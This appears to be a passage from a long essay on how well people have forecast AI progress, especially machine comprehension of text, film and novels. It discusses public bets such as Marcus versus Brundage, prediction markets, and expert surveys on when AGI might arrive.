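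More recent forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were about 7 points too high on a software benchmark, 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on computer security. They also expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

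Most respondents had heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or the survey team's social media posts, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, so the group was not typical of the public. One year's results can't show that forecasters have learned from earlier mistakes, but they are evidence against the idea that people always underestimate progress on benchmarks.

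### The raven and the basketball

In June 2022 Alexander made a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor about a narrow kind of comprehension. Image generators of the time could draw the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, a generator might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander bet that a model could follow such descriptions by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if a model, given ten tries at each prompt, got every detail right at least once for three of the five.

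Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Vitor and others disputed the pictures, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 he found that OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms and announced that he had won.

Even then, his readers argued about a picture celebrating the win, which showed a fox with a raven and a basketball. Some thought the raven was perched on a shoulder that did not belong to the fox. Others thought the basketball was an ordinary orange one in reddish light, until somebody measured the pixels and found it about as red as the fox's lipstick. Although two people had written down the exact prompts, the number of tries and the pass mark, readers could still disagree about what counted as a red basketball.

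Marcus objected that the bet did not resolve his own challenges. In 2014 he had proposed that somebody build a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner Jesse killed. In 2025 he said that nobody had done so. He also argued that developers can train a model on any public example, so success on famous examples is weak evidence of general ability.

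His second point is a fair warning about five prompts that had been online for three years. One reader tested it by making up variations. The model he used correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, with a white cylinder nearby, and it drew a horse riding a cowboy. It made many mistakes with a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed twenty past three. The model had evidently learned more than the five prompts, but it still failed when a description conflicted with most of the photographs it had seen. (Watches in advertisements nearly always show ten past ten.)

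The 2014 challenge still appears to be open, since the best system in Bamman and colleagues' film test did much worse than people. But Marcus set no pass mark, and did not say whether a system may use a transcript or how well known the series can be. A language model could explain Walter White's motives from what fans have written, without watching the series. Present systems would probably do badly on an obscure series with little dialogue. Both Alexander and Marcus could be right, because following a written description of a picture is a much smaller achievement than following any given film.

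### Errors about speed and errors of definition

The 2023 forecasts for mathematics and the 2022 forecast for poker were wrong under any reasonable reading of the question. The forecasts for factual questions might be right under some readings, because the date of success can move by several years depending on how strictly one reads "any" and "better than an expert". The disagreement over essays matters much less. Alexander counted the task as done in 2023, and Levermore thought it had not been done by February of that year, so both could be right.

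The word "feasible" causes a different difficulty, because Levermore could count only what laboratories had published. A leading laboratory may never have put much effort into Angry Birds, so a missed date for a game could mean that the panel was too optimistic or that nobody tried hard enough. He gave a 90 per cent chance that the true number of completed tasks lay between 7 and 15, which is a wide range given that each task should have been either completed or not. After publishing his scores, he changed his mind about the video game StarCraft when a reader sent him evidence.

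With these allowances, forecasters underestimated progress in language and mathematics in the early 2020s, and the 2016 panel was probably too optimistic about games and robots. This record only partly fits the common idea that people expect benchmark results too late and broader achievements too early. Simon and Minsky were too optimistic, but Bar-Hillel was too pessimistic about translation, as were Marcus and Davis about deep learning. The surveys' main dates for human-level AI have not arrived, so nobody can score those forecasts yet.

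Accurate benchmark forecasts do not show which forecasts of human-level AI to believe. In the 2025 exercise, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks measure.

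## What experts now expect, and when

The main surveys of AI experts cover milestones related to understanding, such as AI outperforming professionals at their jobs or making a Nobel-level discovery, but none includes a question about when a machine will understand what it reads. Some of the milestones still give a latest date for particular kinds of understanding. A system that did legal work better than most lawyers would have to understand contracts, so machines would understand contracts by the time such a system existed, and could do so years earlier. Reading tests can give an earliest date, because a system that fully understood novels could answer questions about a new one and so can't arrive before the first system that passes such a test. It could arrive later, since a system might pass the test and still misunderstand a good deal.

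### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

The closest thing to a direct forecast is a bet dated 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage, who thought it would, had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years.

Two of the tasks test comprehension directly:

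- *Film.* The system watches a mainstream film that it has not seen before, without reading reviews or similar material. It has to follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise the film without spoilers or inventions. It also has to answer questions such as who the characters are, what their conflicts and motives are, how these changed, and what the twist was.
- *Novels.* The system reads new mainstream novels, again without reviews, and reliably answers questions about plot, character, conflicts, motives and so on. Its answers have to go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people".

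Two other tasks depend on handling sources well. One is to write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the *New York Times*, without unsupported claims. The other is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. A fifth task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it, which tests whether a system can apply what it has just learned.

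The remaining five are harder to connect with reading. A system would have to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. With little or no human involvement, it would also have to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

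Marcus and Brundage will agree on a panel of judges, who have broad discretion and can take months to decide. The judges will decide which tasks were feasible by the deadline with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count even if no company saw a reason to attempt it. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten separate systems would not count. The terms exclude tasks that require a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

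If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Brundage's chance of winning is *p*, he breaks even when

2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 10/11 ≈ 91 per cent

The sum is less informative than it looks, because both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he chooses the charity. Someone who would have given that charity $20,000 anyway is risking the whole donation for an extra $2,000, so the break-even point is still 91 per cent. Someone who enjoys the argument and doesn't much mind which charity benefits could accept the bet with far less confidence of winning. According to a later note in the terms, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

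Other forecasters were less confident. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance of winning.

### Why comprehension alone would not win the bet

To win the bet, Brundage needs a machine to do eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are things hardly anybody ever does: writing a Pulitzer-winning book, writing an Oscar-winning screenplay and making a Nobel-winning discovery. If a machine could follow every film and novel as well as a person and do the other five tasks, but none of these three, he would still lose. One reader commented under the terms that any of the three would show substantially more than general intelligence, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

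Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 90 per cent chance at each of the seven tasks and a 30 per cent chance at each of the three prize-level ones, and that the results are independent. The chance of at least eight successes is then

0.478 × 0.657 + 0.372 × 0.216 + 0.124 × 0.027 ≈ 0.40

The first number in each product is the chance that AI does exactly seven, six or five of the seven. The second is the chance that it does enough prize-level tasks to make up the difference. In reality, success on one task would tend to go with success on the others, so 40 per cent is only a rough guide. But somebody could be 90 per cent sure that AI will understand novels by the end of 2027 and still expect Brundage to lose.

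Brundage could also win if AI failed at both films and novels, but only if it managed all eight of the other tasks.

### Marcus's count and the mathematics

Marcus thinks AI has made almost no progress on the list. Looking back on 2025, he wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks. On 2 September 2026, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Brundage does not seem to have replied publicly.

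Marcus has a stake in the bet and did not assess each task, so his count is weak evidence by itself. He is probably right about films, since the best system in Bamman and colleagues' test scored about 20 points below people. His case is weaker for novels, at least for questions about a single chapter.

Video games are in between. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that makes and scores forecasts about AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer Claude model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. This is fast progress, but people have written guides to these games for decades. The bet requires new games and allows only minutes or hours. In *Slay the Spire*, a card game, AI agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a setting two levels higher.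 Planned Obsolescence also calls AI agents' writing "poor".

The September count came before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These results matter most for two of the tasks.

The first task is converting proofs. Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author, framed the task, and the bet's terms narrowed it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The judges would pick 20 papers from different areas whose proofs rely on results already in formal libraries, or that someone could connect to those libraries with limited further reading. The system must convert all 20 correctly. A system that succeeded with 95 per cent of such papers would pass only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰).

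Claude has written 17 million lines of Lean, far more formal mathematics than this test is likely to need. But Claude was formalising an argument it had helped to find, whereas the task requires filling in the gaps in somebody else's. A system that can do the first can probably do the second, so this task looks the closest to completion. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt conceded a separate bet in August 2026, accepting that AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

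The second is making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The Riemann hypothesis is as famous as any problem in science, and by early December *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) also referred to AI proofs of the generalised version. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a proof is a *scientific* discovery and whether it shifted a paradigm. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. The Riemann proof also fits "little or no human involvement" less well than most of the October results because of Alpöge's guidance.

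Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, was undecided about what the October release meant. He wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, with no generality at all. He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or how often the system failed. The complaint is reasonable, because hundreds of successes in a thousand attempts would be more impressive than hundreds in a million.

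If the judges accepted mathematics for both tasks, AI could reach eight without writing a prize-winning book or screenplay. It would then need to pass all six remaining tasks, which cover films, novels, biographies, video games, legal briefs and code. Brundage could lose if it failed just one of them, for example by missing a plot twist in a film.

### What the markets say about novels

Marcus had already set the novel task in an open letter to Elon Musk, and predicted that AI would still fail it in 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus disagreed. By December 2024, 402 people had answered *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, and together they gave AI a 99 per cent chance of success before 2030. By October 2025 the forecast had risen to 99.8 per cent, from 415 people, according to a list of questions shown with Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016).

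On Manifold, a site where most people bet play money, the question *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* stood at 96 per cent in April 2025. The lower figure may not reflect more doubt. A trader who bought at 96 per cent would make only about 4 per cent by the end of 2029, or less than 1 per cent a year, so traders had little reason to push the price higher. All these figures predate the models of 2026, but they had almost no room to rise.

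The person who will judge the Manifold question says they will take a novel published after the model finished training, put the whole text in the prompt, and ask questions about it. This prevents the model from relying on other people's essays about the book, which was the weakness of tests that used classic novels, but it doesn't test whether the model can remember the book a week later.

A sceptical trader tested ChatGPT with a short story. A man walks past a mental hospital every morning and hears the patients behind the fence chanting "10". One day he looks through a hole in the fence, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the patients begin to chant "11". ChatGPT answered that the man's cry had somehow changed the number, and that it had no particular meaning. More than a year later, somebody gave the story to DeepSeek-R1, which correctly answered that the patients were counting the people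 they had poked. The joke is old, so its explanation could have been in R1's training data, but it could have been in ChatGPT's too.

The forecasters may still be too confident that the question will have a clear answer. On the older Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 33 per cent chance that the 2018 Winograd Schema Challenge would bring significant progress, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. The word "reliably" leaves similar room for argument, because people may disagree about whether a model that gets 19 out of 20 questions right is reliable. In the same December 2024 snapshot, Metaculus forecasters also gave the film task a 99 per cent chance of being solved before 2030, although films have since proved much harder for models than written chapters.

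### Dates from the rival camps

The best-known researchers on each side give more similar dates than their views of understanding would suggest. LeCun, who thinks that text is not enough, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and warned that it could take much longer. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model in three to five years. Hinton, who thinks that language models already understand, said in August 2025 that a reasonable bet for general intelligence was between five and twenty years. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever gave the same range for a system that can learn as well as a person.

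Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50 per cent, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The scorecard also gives the Metaculus community's forecast as of February 2026, which was a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. Li has mostly avoided the subject, and said in 2024 that she did not know what AGI meant. Her 2025 essay on spatial intelligence gives only an order of events, with creative tools first, then robots, and the largest benefits to science later.

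Most of these estimates were made before the mathematical results of late 2026, so some of the researchers may have changed their minds. LeCun's range and Hinton's both include the early 2030s, but LeCun allowed time for a new architecture, while Hinton expected more from the kind of system that already exists. If human-level AI did arrive in 2032, the date alone would not show which of them was right about understanding.

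The most direct survey evidence on that disagreement comes from a survey of 475 researchers, reported in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of AI research. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, writes that 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. This result supports Russell's view that larger networks and more data would not be enough. It does not show that the missing idea concerns reading, because the respondents could have been thinking of planning, memory or robots.

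The result also doesn't give a date. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) cites it as a reason to doubt that AGI is near, but that follows only if nobody finds a new approach in the meantime. Sutskever has come to doubt that scaling is enough, yet he still gives a range that starts at five years. It is also hard to say what counted as a "current approach" in early 2025. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which was then a smaller part of training. Respondents could disagree about whether the models of 2026 are a scaled-up version of the same approach or something new.

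### Professionals at their desks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most careful recent survey. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute questioned its standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

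1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

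These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80 per cent chance. Once the other 20 per cent is included, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent by 2050, and they reach 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

The panel was also forecasting its own opinion, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. If experts argue for years over the definition, that date could be later than AGI's actual arrival. Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, after readers pointed out an error in how it had described an earlier question of this type.

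To reach this milestone, a system would have to outperform nine out of ten editors, solicitors and intelligence analysts at nearly everything they do at a desk. Much of that work consists of reading documents, deciding how far to trust them, and remembering them when they matter. A system that could do all this would understand and contextualise text by any test of performance. But it would still miss the milestone if it fell short in one occupation or cost six times as much as a person. So even if the experts' estimate of 2050 is right for AGI, it is late for machine understanding.

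The experts' forecasts for AGI may well be too slow too. The panel also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how long a software task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Mathematics was similar. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or helping substantially to solve one, by 2040. The solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, came in 2026.

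Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd reckons that someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take between six and 18 months would have done well.

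There are exceptions. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman performance at anything digital by the end of 2027, which Marcus describes as the old forecast with a new date. A group that underestimated progress by 2026 could still be right about 2050 if the last few occupations are much harder to automate than the rest.

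### Nobel-level discovery

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports an August 2026 poll of the company's staff and American adults about a different milestone. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public.

Anthropic's staff see new models before other people do, which should help them forecast. But they probably joined the company because they already expected AI to advance quickly, and they benefit if others expect it too. The poll is therefore better evidence of what people inside a leading laboratory believe than of what will happen.

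The milestone would show less about how well a system understands what it reads than the title of the prize suggests. A system that made a major discovery would probably have understood a good deal of earlier work, as a scientist must. But it could make the discovery in a field where a computer or a laboratory test can check each attempt, and still accept a fake eye disease as real.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

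Much of the disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different things. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, compares three forecasts. One is the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without a definition. Another comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whose group forecasts when AI will be able to replace the people who write code at an AI company. The third is the Forecasting Research Institute's. With one more of the institute's questions added, the forecasts look like this:

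| Milestone | Forecaster | Date | Understanding of text required |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | 2027 | Impossible to say |
| AI replaces the coders at an AI company | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 2028 | Code, specifications and technical papers |
| 80 per cent success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2030 | Code and instructions |
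| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | Nearly everything people read at work |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same panel answered both questions in the same survey, and its median dates for the two milestones were twenty years apart. In Grace's surveys, respondents gave dates decades apart even for two descriptions of what should be almost the same milestone.

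Experts can also disagree about whether the same system is AGI because they define the term differently. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, asked several researchers what they thought. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who helped establish the term, said a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less. They disagreed about whether AGI must learn efficiently, which is a question of definition rather than a forecast, and no new benchmark score would settle it.

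But forecasts still range widely when experts share a definition. On the institute's AGI question, the median expert's middle 50 per cent runs from 2039 to 2065. Murphy and colleagues found that across all the panel's questions in 2025, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Everyone answered the same questions, so different milestones can't explain either half, although people may have interpreted the wording differently.

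Anthropic's two groups also differed by 52 percentage points on the same question. They largely agreed about what AI could already do, so most of that gap must come from what they expect to happen next.
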